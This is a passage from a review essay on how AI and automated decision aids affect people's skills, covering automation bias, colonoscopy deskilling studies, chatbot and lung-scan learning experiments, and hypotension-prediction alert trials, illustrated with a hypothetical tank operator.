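At the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct diagnoses, the aid in Manzey and colleagues' study gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed that fault, so it wasn't especially hard. The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many people followed the wrong diagnosis.

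Failure to check explains only part of this. Eleven of the 18 students had looked up every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had checked and how they related to each other. The results suggest that some people follow wrong advice because they don't check everything, some see the contradiction but trust the aid anyway, and others look at the readings without really processing them. A failure of the aid also affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice did.

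This makes the good diagnosis scores in the last block of the first experiment a little less reassuring. Students can learn to open the right gauges as part of a fixed response to an alert, clicking on the same three readings whenever a diagnosis appears and then ordering the repair. A student who does this looks diligent in the computer's records but gets little practice at diagnosis. Most students can't have done this most of the time, since their scores improved. But a supervisor can't tell whether operators are still learning just by counting how often they check the gauges.

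Wrong advice may do more harm if it recommends an action. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them how to respond. Both aids helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, but the one that recommended a response did more harm. Pilots followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Rovira and others found something similar in a study of military command decisions. The life-support experiment did not, but with 14 people per group it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

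In all these cases people knew enough to reject the advice but didn't. The problem would be worse if they had never learned anything independently of the aid. Model blindness occurs when people rely on a decision aid whose model of the situation is simplified or wrong, and their own decisions get worse as a result.

Suppose guidance software at the tank assumes a 4-minute valve lag, and a new operator has learned everything they know about the valve from the software. If the lag grows to 10 minutes, both will be wrong in the same way, and the operator won't catch the error by checking the advice against what the software taught them. An operator who had learned the lag by watching the level after closing the valve would have an independent reason to object.

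One possible remedy is to let people see the situation before they see the advice. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* with 180 people recruited online, who decided whether to land a probe on Mars. At the start, some participants saw information about the satellites, the weather and the angle of entry, and some of these also had to answer questions about it. The others never saw it. Everyone then judged the planned landing from six charts, saw the AI's judgment and made a final decision. The AI was always right in half of the experiment and right 60 per cent of the time in the other half, where it failed under one particular condition that the researchers did not reveal.

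People who had the background information made better judgments both before and after they saw the AI's view. They were also better at working out where the AI tended to fail, so they had learned something about the automation that could protect them from adopting its mistakes. But it is hard to tell how much of their advantage came from learning more and how much came from simply having more information. Someone who can't see the weather can't discover that an AI fails in dust storms. A test in which everyone had the same information would show whether people who got it first had learned anything they could use later.

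### Help with systems that are hard to learn

The case for guidance is strongest in slow, complicated systems, where delays and competing causes make it hard to learn from outcomes alone.

*Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993) compared different kinds of help in an experiment where people managed simulated software projects. Such projects involve delays because new staff take time to become useful. People given cognitive feedback performed best, followed by those given feedforward. Those given only outcome feedback did poorly.

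That ranking supports giving people explanations over giving them advice or leaving them to work everything out for themselves. But it compares only performance, so it doesn't show whether cognitive feedback taught people how projects behave.

Help also takes up attention. Lerch and Harter (2001), in *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*, point out that monitoring a system and deciding what to do about it compete for the same attention when the system keeps changing in the meantime. In their two studies, some kinds of support made people's decisions worse. An operator reading three lines about the valve's lag isn't watching the tank fill, so an explanation that would be useful the day before may be a distraction during the event.

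Feedforward avoids this problem because people receive it before they start. Gonzalez found in 2005 that feedforward in the form of an expert's example improved learning and retention in a dynamic task, while outcome feedback had no effect. Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger then tested written advice in *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario*. Students with no military experience defended an airfield in a video game ten times, and had to destroy the attackers while keeping at least 75 per cent of their own forces. Before each battle they predicted how likely they were to win. One group then read ten pieces of advice from an army officer with 22 years' experience, while the other went straight into the game.

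The advice did not reliably improve people's predictions or how often they won. In the second half of the experiment, the group with advice won faster. Its predictions also depended on how many enemy helicopters it had destroyed in the previous battle. Helicopters were important for winning, and the officer had warned about them. These results suggest the advice may have had some effect, but they come from exploratory analyses of only nine people in each group. The researchers also report that performance rose significantly over the ten battles with advice and not significantly without it, but this doesn't show that the advice group improved more.

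The form of the advice may have limited what people learned. Some of it consisted of rules, such as ordering certain soldiers to attack any helicopters that appear. A beginner can learn from this rule what to do about a helicopter, but not why helicopters decide the battle or what to do when those soldiers are pinned down elsewhere. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the advice was too general and perhaps better suited to people who already knew some tactics. They also propose showing the situation and the expert's response, possibly as an animation.

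Examples have worked well for learning to write. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues studied people learning to write cover letters. Practising with an AI tool improved their skill more than feedback from human editors did. In a further experiment, people who only saw a letter written by the AI did as well afterwards as people who had practised with the tool.

An example letter is a complete answer, like a revealed chess move, but the reader can study how its parts fit together at leisure, while the chess player has a game to continue. The reader also can't simply copy the example, because the next letter will be about a different job. Writing a letter involves no delays or hidden variables, so a good example shows nearly everything that matters. A recording of an expert at the tank shows when they closed the valve, but not the calculation behind the timing.

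### Why help during practice can hurt later

Motor learning researchers studied this problem long before AI advice existed. When people practise a movement, such as sliding a lever a certain distance with their eyes closed, an experimenter can tell them after each attempt how far off they were. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments on this kind of feedback in 1984. Their guidance hypothesis is that feedback guides people towards the right movement during practice, but that people can come to depend on it and do worse when it stops. Someone who is always told the size of the error has less need to notice how the right movement feels, and that feeling is all they can rely on once the feedback stops.

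If the hypothesis is right, the group with more help will do better in practice and worse afterwards. An operator who hears "close the valve now" every time has little need to notice the tank's level, how fast it is rising or how long the valve takes to close.

The comparison with the motor experiments has limits. Feedback in those experiments came after the attempt, so people had to make one. A prescription comes before the action and can replace the attempt, which could make dependence worse. But a lever gives people a clear sensation to learn from on every trial, while a tank with a long lag does not, so an operator without help might learn the wrong thing or nothing at all. The findings on outcome feedback in dynamic tasks suggest this risk is real.

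Gajos and Mamykina looked for the same effect in AI advice in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). In three experiments, people made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI help. In the first, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before they chose. They chose better than without help, but they did not learn. In the second, people made their own choice first and then saw the recommendation and the explanation. Their final decisions improved, but again they did not learn. In the third, people saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer, and they both chose better and learned.

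People learned nothing in the second experiment, which is surprising. We would expect someone who has just committed to an answer to want to know why it was wrong, just as we would expect an operator who guesses before looking at a forecast to learn from the difference. Perhaps people only compared the two answers, changed theirs if necessary and skipped the explanation. If so, making operators guess first won't teach them anything unless they also have a reason to find out where the guess went wrong.

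The third experiment is the best evidence that an explanation can teach more when no recommendation comes with it. But participants made decisions one at a time, with no time limit and all the relevant facts in front of them, and the explanation contained what they needed to reach the answer. An operator who has been given an explanation of the valve's lag still has to read the tank correctly and act in time, and will sometimes fail to stop a spill that a prescription would have prevented.

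### Does the operator have to connect the situation to the action?

One possible explanation for these results is that people learn from guidance when they still have to work out for themselves which action fits the situation. They have to do this when they get an attention signal in chess or an explanation without a recommendation, but not when a button reveals the best move. This would also explain why attention signals helped weaker players less, since those players may not have been able to work out the move even when prompted to try.

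Two results don't fit so well. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study improved at manual control even though the aid had chosen their actions for them. People also learned from an expert's example and from a finished cover letter, both of which show the whole answer.

The account fits these results if people can also make the connection before or after they act. The students had learned on the first day which action went with which fault, so the list only reminded them. The readers of the cover letter could work out afterwards why it was good. In this version of the account, an answer harms learning when it arrives at a time when people have reason to move on rather than think about it.

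This account seems plausible, but it could explain almost any result, because researchers can always say that people who learned made the connection and people who didn't learn skipped it. To test it, they would have to control whether people make the connection, or measure that separately from what people learn.

The tank could be used for such an experiment. Two groups of beginners would get the same alert with the same instruction to close the valve, and one of these groups would also have to predict, before the instruction took effect, the level at which the water would stop. A third group would get the explanation about the lag but no instruction. After a few days' practice, everyone would run the tank without help, first with the usual valve and then with one that takes 10 minutes. They would need to see the slower valve work once before the test, because otherwise they couldn't know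 to allow for its lag.

If the account is right, the people who predicted the level should cope with the slower valve better than those who only followed the instruction, even though both groups received the same advice. If the two groups do equally well, making the connection is not what matters. The group with the explanation would probably spill more water during practice, and the extra spillage would show how much performance suffers when beginners are left to work out the action for themselves.

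## What can people do once the aid is removed?

Researchers have taken aids away from doctors, medical trainees, school students and online volunteers, then measured their performance. Some did worse than people who had never had the aid, some did about as well as before, and some did better.

### What to compare an unaided score with

Suppose trainees with a predictive alert prevent the tank from overflowing in 95 per cent of runs, but in only 70 per cent once the alert is removed. Whether the alert helped or harmed their learning depends on how a group that trained without it performs. Training with the alert helped if that group succeeds in 60 per cent of runs, and harmed if it succeeds in 80 per cent.

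Researchers can test experts before they get the aid and again after it is removed, so that each expert serves as their own comparison. But anything else that changed between the two tests also affects the result.

The timing of the test also matters. Just after losing an aid, people may be annoyed or out of the habit of trying. This could fade within days, but so could something they have just learned. The test cases also have to be new, so that nobody can pass from memory.

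### Colonoscopies on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark likely growths on the screen. It marks only what is already in view, so it gives no advance warning. The task still resembles an operator's monitoring because the doctor watches for a long time and only occasionally finds something.

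In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, whether the software was on depended on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

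Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. But the study had no centres that went without AI during the same months. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the four centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many procedures. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The largest falls also came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

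On the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. This doesn't settle the question, because the doctors may have become less careful even with the software on, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that doctors came to over-rely on AI and were less motivated and less focused without it. If they are right, some randomised trials have overestimated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in the comparison examinations were also using AI on other days.

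*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling (the loss of an existing skill) only in this Polish study and treated it as an early signal.

Even if the effect is real, the doctors probably changed how they searched, since people with 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark may keep waiting when the AI is off. The doctor would then still be relying on the alert after its removal, even with an intact mental model. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so doctors may mostly have missed less serious growths. Advanced adenomas are uncommon, though, and the study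 could have been too small to detect a moderate change.

### When the AI has gone for good

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 doctors in Norway. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

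| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI was statistically significant. After it was removed, their odds of finding a growth were practically the same as before they had it (an odds ratio of 1.03), once the analysis allowed for who did each examination. The unadjusted average still showed more than half of the improvement because three of these seven doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Those three had found the fewest growths from the start, so the average shifted towards their more successful colleagues.

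This could mean that the AI neither improved nor harmed the doctors' skills. But the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, and doctors early in their careers might improve over that time anyway, in which case the AI could have limited their improvement. Checking this would require a comparison group that never had the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed between the two countries because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The results may also differ because the Norwegian measure ignored growths smaller than 5 mm, which people are presumably most likely to miss. In addition, the experienced Norwegian doctors got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

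If the loss is temporary, operators are most at risk during an outage. The Polish study resembles a plant where the alert system is down for one shift, while the Norwegian study resembles one that has withdrawn the alert and given people time to readjust.

A three-year study by Okumura and others found that detection without AI did not decline after AI came into use. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors can improve for many other reasons over three years.

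### Ten to fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments with chatbots have the comparison group that the colonoscopy studies lack. In Bastani and colleagues' school mathematics experiment, a version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm of unrestricted access. This does not show that the hints taught students more than ordinary practice does.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports losses after much shorter use. In the first experiment, American adults recruited online worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of them had GPT-5 to help. The AI already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed it without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had been given the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others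 solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

The first experiment exaggerated the gap. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers instead screened participants with a test before the AI was available, and analysed data from 585 people. The gap shrank to 71 versus 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people solved 76 per cent of the final problems after using the AI and 89 per cent without it, and they again skipped more.

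In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. This fits the school result, but here people chose how to use the AI. Those who had access to it but never used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for those who never had access. Unused access could hardly have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably different to begin with, even though the first test had found no significant differences.

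Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, but the people with the AI had missed some practice and may also have become less willing to work. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. People who get answers immediately also don't find out what they could have done by themselves.

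Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping. An operator watching the level in a tank rise has much more reason to keep trying. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

### Trainees who learned from a diagnostic AI

The best evidence that people can learn from a predictive system comes from a study of 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught them to judge from lung scans whether a growth was malignant. The predictions were diagnoses, so again there was no lead time.

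In the first of two experiments, 336 trainees attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. For half of them, the workshop included the AI's output, which outlined the growth and gave the probability of cancer and seven measurements, such as the growth's volume. Everyone then judged 30 new scans, half of each group with the AI and half without. The table shows their average accuracy.

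| | No AI for the 30 scans | AI for the 30 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The left-hand column shows results from the unaided test. Trainees who had learned with the AI scored 3.2 percentage points higher than trainees who had never had it, a small but statistically significant gain.

Trainees who had learned with the AI were also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their accuracy. Someone who is 80 per cent sure on average but right 68 per cent of the time has a gap of 12 points. The average gap was 10.2 points for trainees who had learned with the AI and 13.6 for those who had not. The first group may not have become better at judging their own ability, however. If most trainees were overconfident, a rise of 3.2 points in accuracy would account for almost all of the 3.4-point difference, even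 if their confidence stayed the same.

The evidence that trainees learned to spot the AI's errors is weaker. When trainees had the AI for the 30 scans, those who had also learned with it accepted more of its correct classifications. But on the five scans it got wrong, they rejected its answer 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for trainees from the other workshop. He and colleagues report a clear advantage, 81.2 versus 70.5 per cent, only when the AI must give a probability of at least 95 per cent for its answer to count as "malignant".

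Judging by the reported statistics, that cutoff raises the number of scans the AI gets "wrong" from five to 13. At least eight of these must be cancers that the AI had rated between 50 and 95 per cent likely to be malignant. A trainee who saw "90 per cent" and answered "malignant" would count as having overruled the AI. The results are therefore better evidence that trainees learned when to agree with the AI than that they learned to catch its mistakes.

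The second experiment found a larger gain. Trainees who had the AI for the first 15 scans were right 87.7 per cent of the time on the next 15, which they read without it, compared with 77.8 per cent for trainees who had never had it. Another group, which had seen the marked growth and its probability during the workshop but not the seven measurements, reached 82.4 per cent and was no better calibrated than the group without AI.

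Several differences may explain why these trainees gained when people using a chatbot for fractions lost. The scan stays visible next to the prediction, as He and colleagues point out, and the trainee still has to make a diagnosis. The best performers were also offered money. The comparison groups differed too in the feedback they received. Liu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after a wrong answer, so the AI mainly added a way to avoid the work. The trainees without AI apparently had no answer key while they judged the scans, so an AI that was right on 25 of 30 was a good substitute for one.

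If that explains the difference, people should learn most from an aid where they otherwise get little feedback. Operators of plants with long delays are often in this position, but they also have more trouble finding out when the aid is wrong.

Learning from the same AI may also lead people to make the same mistakes. He and colleagues calculated how often a majority of three trainees would be right. For trainees who had the AI only in the workshop, the figure was 73.3 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. That shortfall of 6.4 points was larger than the 5.1 points for trainees who never had the AI and the 2.3 points for those who had it only while judging the scans. The difference between the first two groups is small, but it suggests that if two control-room operators both learned a process from the same alert, the second may be more likely to miss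 whatever the first one missed.

### Working alone before asking for help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) examines what people did while help was available. In each puzzle, the 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked without help for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes during which two groups could request help, then without help again. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each request revealed the correct place of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. A third group could get no help. Everyone saw the solution after each puzzle.

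In the final phase, the three groups were equally accurate, but the group with cheap help was slower, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never been able to get help and 87 for people with expensive help. All the groups had improved, and the cheap-help group had improved least on a measure combining speed and accuracy. The evidence for that last difference is weak and would not pass the usual test of statistical significance.

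The researchers then calculated the share of time each person had spent working alone before the first request. People with a larger share gained more skill, after adjusting for their initial skill. The number of requests did not predict skill gains. So someone who thought for two minutes and then asked three times may have learned more than someone who asked once, straight away.

Participants decided when to ask for help, so the comparison was not randomised. Those who were learning quickly may have asked later because they needed less help. The estimated link was also barely distinguishable from zero.

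The researchers used people's results in the study's middle phase to predict their results in the last phase. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who had not. A manager who judges which operators can cope with an outage by how well they work with the alert would probably make the same mistake.

### Verification learning theory

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) could explain some of these results. It proposes that what people can still do months later depends mainly on the checks they made during practice. A check is a genuine attempt to apply the relevant rule to the evidence before seeing the explanation. The attempt counts even if it fails, but copying a correct answer from the AI does not.

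The theory concerns people who see an AI's verdict while judging whether evidence supports a claim. After each judgment, they get a correct explanation from another source. For example, the claim might be that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. Someone can copy the AI's verdict that this evidence is insufficient without reading about the trial. But if asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict, they have to notice who took part.

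When a task allows copying, people check more if they doubt the AI. The model calculates how reliable they think it is:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (κ + verdicts seen),

where κ is the number of verdicts that the original statement is worth to them. Suppose someone learns that an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and gives this the weight of ten verdicts. If the next 20 verdicts are all correct, perceived reliability rises to (8 + 20) ÷ 30, or 93 per cent, and the person checks less. Each check strengthens the person's memory of the rule, which fades between uses. Reading an explanation without having checked strengthens it much less.

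The theory predicts that an AI that is always right may teach people less than one they believe to be fallible, even if both give the same verdicts. The difference should disappear when the task can't be done without checking. In Trattner's simulations, simulated people checked 16 per cent of claims with an AI they believed was perfect, 40 per cent when they had heard that it made errors but never saw any, and 57 per cent when it did make errors. Ninety days later, the second and third groups scored 2.4 and 3.6 percentage points higher than the first. Requiring a check every time added 5.8 points. These are typical results across many settings of a model that assumes the theory is true, so they are not evidence for it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Trattner presents no experiment.

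The closest rival theory is that doubt also makes people check more thoroughly or read the explanation more carefully. If people who doubt the AI still learn more when everyone has to check, the rival theory is right. But the simulated difference is so small that a study would need about 530 people per group to rule out a two-point effect.

Liu and colleagues' finding that people who copied answers did worst fits the theory, as do Wu and colleagues' results on working alone, but neither experiment measured checking directly. The lung scan results fit less well. Beginners can't check a feature they don't yet know how to recognise, and Trattner accepts that they can learn a lot just by studying worked examples. The theory also doesn't cover the loss of existing skills, so it cannot explain the Polish colonoscopy results.

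Computer records may not show whether a check was genuine. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, 11 students opened every reading that contradicted a wrong diagnosis but still followed the diagnosis. Under this theory, they would have learned from those readings only if they had tried to work out what was wrong.

The theory also assumes that people find out whether each verdict was right, and at the tank they often can't. Suppose an operator knows that 70 per cent of alerts are true and gives this knowledge the weight of ten alerts. They close the valve in response to 100 alerts and never see an overflow. If they count all 100 alerts as correct, perceived reliability climbs to (7 + 100) ÷ 110, or 97 per cent. They would then check less and less, though the alerts are no more reliable than before. This goes beyond Trattner's claims, but it follows from the formula if operators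 believe they prevented an overflow each time.

### Minutes or months, answers or alerts

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | How researchers formed the comparison | Use of the aid | What the aid gave | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before and after | Three months, on some days | Marks on the screen | Worse than before |
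| Pedersen and colleagues | Before, during and after | About 100 or more examinations for most doctors | Marks on the screen | No clear change |
| Liu and colleagues | Random assignment | 10 to 15 minutes | Answers or hints on request | Worse than without AI |
| He and colleagues | Random assignment | A 25-minute workshop or 15 scans | A probability and marked features | Better than without AI |
| Wu and colleagues | Random assignment | 20 minutes | Part of the answer, at a price | Equally accurate, slower with cheap help |

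The three experiments with random assignment lasted less than a day, and the two long studies did not randomly assign participants. We therefore have good evidence that aids can change what people do immediately after using them, but much weaker evidence about what happens after months of use. Liu and colleagues cite one trial that helps fill this gap, in which Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

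The type of help seems to matter too. People did worst after using an AI that could do the whole task for them. An instruction to close the valve is closer to that kind of help than an alert that reads only "overflow in 8 minutes". The alert leaves more of the work to the operator, and in that way is more like a mark on a scan. But this comparison is only an analogy, because none of the aids in the table predicted a future event.

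### From still pictures to a filling tank

Controlling a tank differs from diagnosing lung scans because the operator has to act in time, and each action affects what happens next. A scan stays the same while a trainee looks at it, and a wrong diagnosis doesn't make the next scan harder.

Some of the findings should still carry over, because operators also have to notice things and judge what they mean, and they can stop searching because they expect an alert to do it for them. Colonoscopy is the closest of these tasks to monitoring a plant, because the doctor decides where to look and can miss something that passes out of view. Trainee operators could also learn to recognise dangerous states of the tank from labelled examples, such as "64 cm, rising 2 cm a minute, valve lag 4 minutes: still safe", much as other trainees learned from scans. But someone who learned only the labels for a 4-minute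 lag would get them wrong for a 10-minute lag.

Experiments on static judgments could underestimate how much an alert limits learning. In the scan and fraction experiments, everyone worked on the same cases with or without the aid. At a tank, the alert changes which cases people see. A trainee who always closes the 4-minute valve at 64 cm never sees the level go above 72 cm. Without the alert, that trainee might wait until 77 cm, and the water would rise to 85 cm, 5 cm more than the tank can hold. A trainee who had practised without the alert would probably have made this mistake already and learned from it.

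Studies could overestimate how much lasting difficulty operators have after an alert is removed. In a tank, for example, the level keeps moving after the operator acts, which gives some feedback even without an explanation. An operator who has lost the alert might relearn the timing after a few attempts, as long as the first ones don't cause serious damage.

A static test can also miss the skill that has declined. When the students in Manzey and colleagues' study lost their aid, only their manual control showed signs of harm, and a test of diagnosis alone would not have measured that.

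## What have predictive alerts changed in operating theatres?

The colonoscopy software marked growths that were already in view, but some anaesthetists use software that predicts problems minutes ahead. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a patient becomes more likely to develop low blood pressure during surgery. Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of monitoring equipment, developed it, and researchers have compared operations with and without it in several trials. The trials show how doctors respond to a predictive alert when a patient's health may depend on it. The advice given with the alert varied between trials, so they also offer some evidence on whether the advice made a difference.

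### The alert and the second screen

Anaesthetic drugs, blood loss and the surgeon's movements can all lower blood pressure. Anaesthetists watch the mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. The trials generally define hypotension as a mean pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Patients who have hypotension during surgery more often die or suffer kidney or heart damage, but it isn't clear how much of this harm the low pressure causes.

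A sensor usually records the pressure wave of each heartbeat through a tube in the patient's artery. Every 20 seconds, the software calculates a new index score from features of this wave. In most of the trials, the alert came at a score of 85.

The score doesn't show why the pressure is about to fall. To find the cause, the doctor can open a second screen with further readings. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in Athens that combined these readings with fixed treatment rules. The table simplifies these rules.

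| Reading on the second screen | Likely cause | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The heart pumps over 10% less blood per beat than before, or the amount varies by more than 12% | Too little fluid | 250 ml of fluid |
| Low resistance or elasticity in the arteries | Widened blood vessels | A drug that narrows them |
| Pressure rises slowly at each beat | Weak heartbeat | A drug that strengthens it |

Tsoumpa and colleagues write that these rules made the anaesthetist think about the cause. They may have, but a doctor could also follow them by comparing a few readings with their cut-offs and giving the matching treatment, without thinking about the patient's circulation.

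### Less low pressure, but no fewer complications

Many of the trials use a measure that combines how far the pressure fell with how long it stayed low:

time-weighted average = (mmHg below 65 × minutes below 65) ÷ length of the operation in minutes.

A patient who spends 10 minutes at 60 mmHg in a 200-minute operation scores 5 × 10 ÷ 200, or 0.25 mmHg.

*Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension* (Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for a trial at two Cleveland hospitals. The trial later found no benefit among 214 patients, but Wijnberge and colleagues (2020) found a large reduction in hypotension in a trial of 60 patients that used a treatment protocol. *Hypotension Prediction Index guided Goal Directed therapy and the amount of Hypotension* (Frassanito, Giuri and colleagues, 2023) compares two groups in Rome that both had protocols.

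In *Acumen™ hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension* (2024), Bao, Kumar and colleagues used the index for every patient in their trial and compared them with earlier patients at the same 11 American hospitals. *Year in Review 2025* describes a lung surgery trial by Habicher and colleagues. The largest trial in the table, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), had 917 patients at 28 hospitals in Spain and Jordan.

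| Trial | Patients | Alert or trigger | Freedom to ignore it | Treatment advice | Hypotension, with the index v without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 214 | 85 | Free to choose any response | Recommended scheme and a researcher's suggestion | No reduction |
| Wijnberge and colleagues | 60 | 85 | Protocol set the response | Protocol | 0.10 v 0.44 mmHg (time-weighted) |
| Tsoumpa and colleagues | 99 | 85 | Told to act at once | Protocol | 8.7 v 24.2 minutes (median) |
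| Frassanito and colleagues | 60 | 85 | Protocol recommended a response | A different protocol in each group | 7 v 35 minutes (median) |
| Bao and colleagues | 406 | Above 85 for two updates | Free to ignore it | Coaching and the second screen | 9 v 25 minutes (mean, earlier patients) |
| Habicher and colleagues | 150 | 70 | Protocol set the response | Protocol | Shorter with the index |
| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues | 917 | Above 80 | Protocol recommended a response | Protocol | Not measured |

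*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight randomised trials with 1,534 patients. On average, patients whose doctors used the index spent about 20 minutes less with low blood pressure. But they did not have significantly fewer kidney injuries, complications or deaths, or significantly shorter hospital stays. Most of the data on those outcomes came from one trial of 917 patients, in which 6.1 per cent of patients in the index group had a moderate or severe kidney injury, compared with 7.0 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

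The index did change how doctors treated patients. In the 917-patient trial, they gave drugs to support blood pressure to 89 per cent of patients in the index group and 77 per cent of the rest. Either the extra treatment prevented too little hypotension to matter, or preventing hypotension helps patients less than doctors had hoped.

### Acting on nine alerts in ten

In Athens, doctors acted on 91 per cent of alerts. Tsoumpa and colleagues give three main reasons why doctors did not act on the rest: the doctor had already begun treatment, the surgery was causing a brief fall in blood pressure, or the doctor had alarm fatigue and ignored the alert. Only the last is a clear failure to respond. A doctor who knows that the surgeon is causing a brief dip has information that the software lacks.

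In the Cleveland trial, by contrast, more than half of the alerts led to no treatment. Tsoumpa and colleagues point out that when those doctors did act, hypotension fell by 57 per cent. Treating the other alerts might not have worked as well, because the doctors chose which alerts to act on and may have picked the patients whose problem was easiest to treat.

Acting on nearly every alert also leads to unnecessary treatment, because many alerts are false. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, studied recordings from 91 patients in Amsterdam whose doctors could not see the index. Hypotension followed 31 per cent of alerts triggered as soon as the index reached 85, and 56 per cent of those triggered only after it had stayed there for 40 seconds. If doctors treated 91 per cent of all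 alerts, true or false, every 100 alerts would lead to about 63 unnecessary treatments with the immediate alert and 40 with the delayed one.

The side effects in Athens suggest that something like this happened. Patients in the index group spent a median of 24 minutes with a mean pressure above 100 mmHg, compared with 11 minutes in the other group. Tsoumpa and colleagues suspect overtreatment, though they cite earlier research that did not link high pressure during surgery to the same harms as low pressure. In Rome, 15 of the 30 patients with the index had a period above 110 mmHg, compared with four of the 30 without it.

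These high readings could help doctors recognise when a drug was unnecessary, provided they connect the reading with the earlier alert. An anaesthetist who gives an unneeded drug may see the pressure climb to 105 mmHg, whereas an operator who closes the tank's valve at a false alert sees nothing unusual afterwards.

### Did the guidance make the difference?

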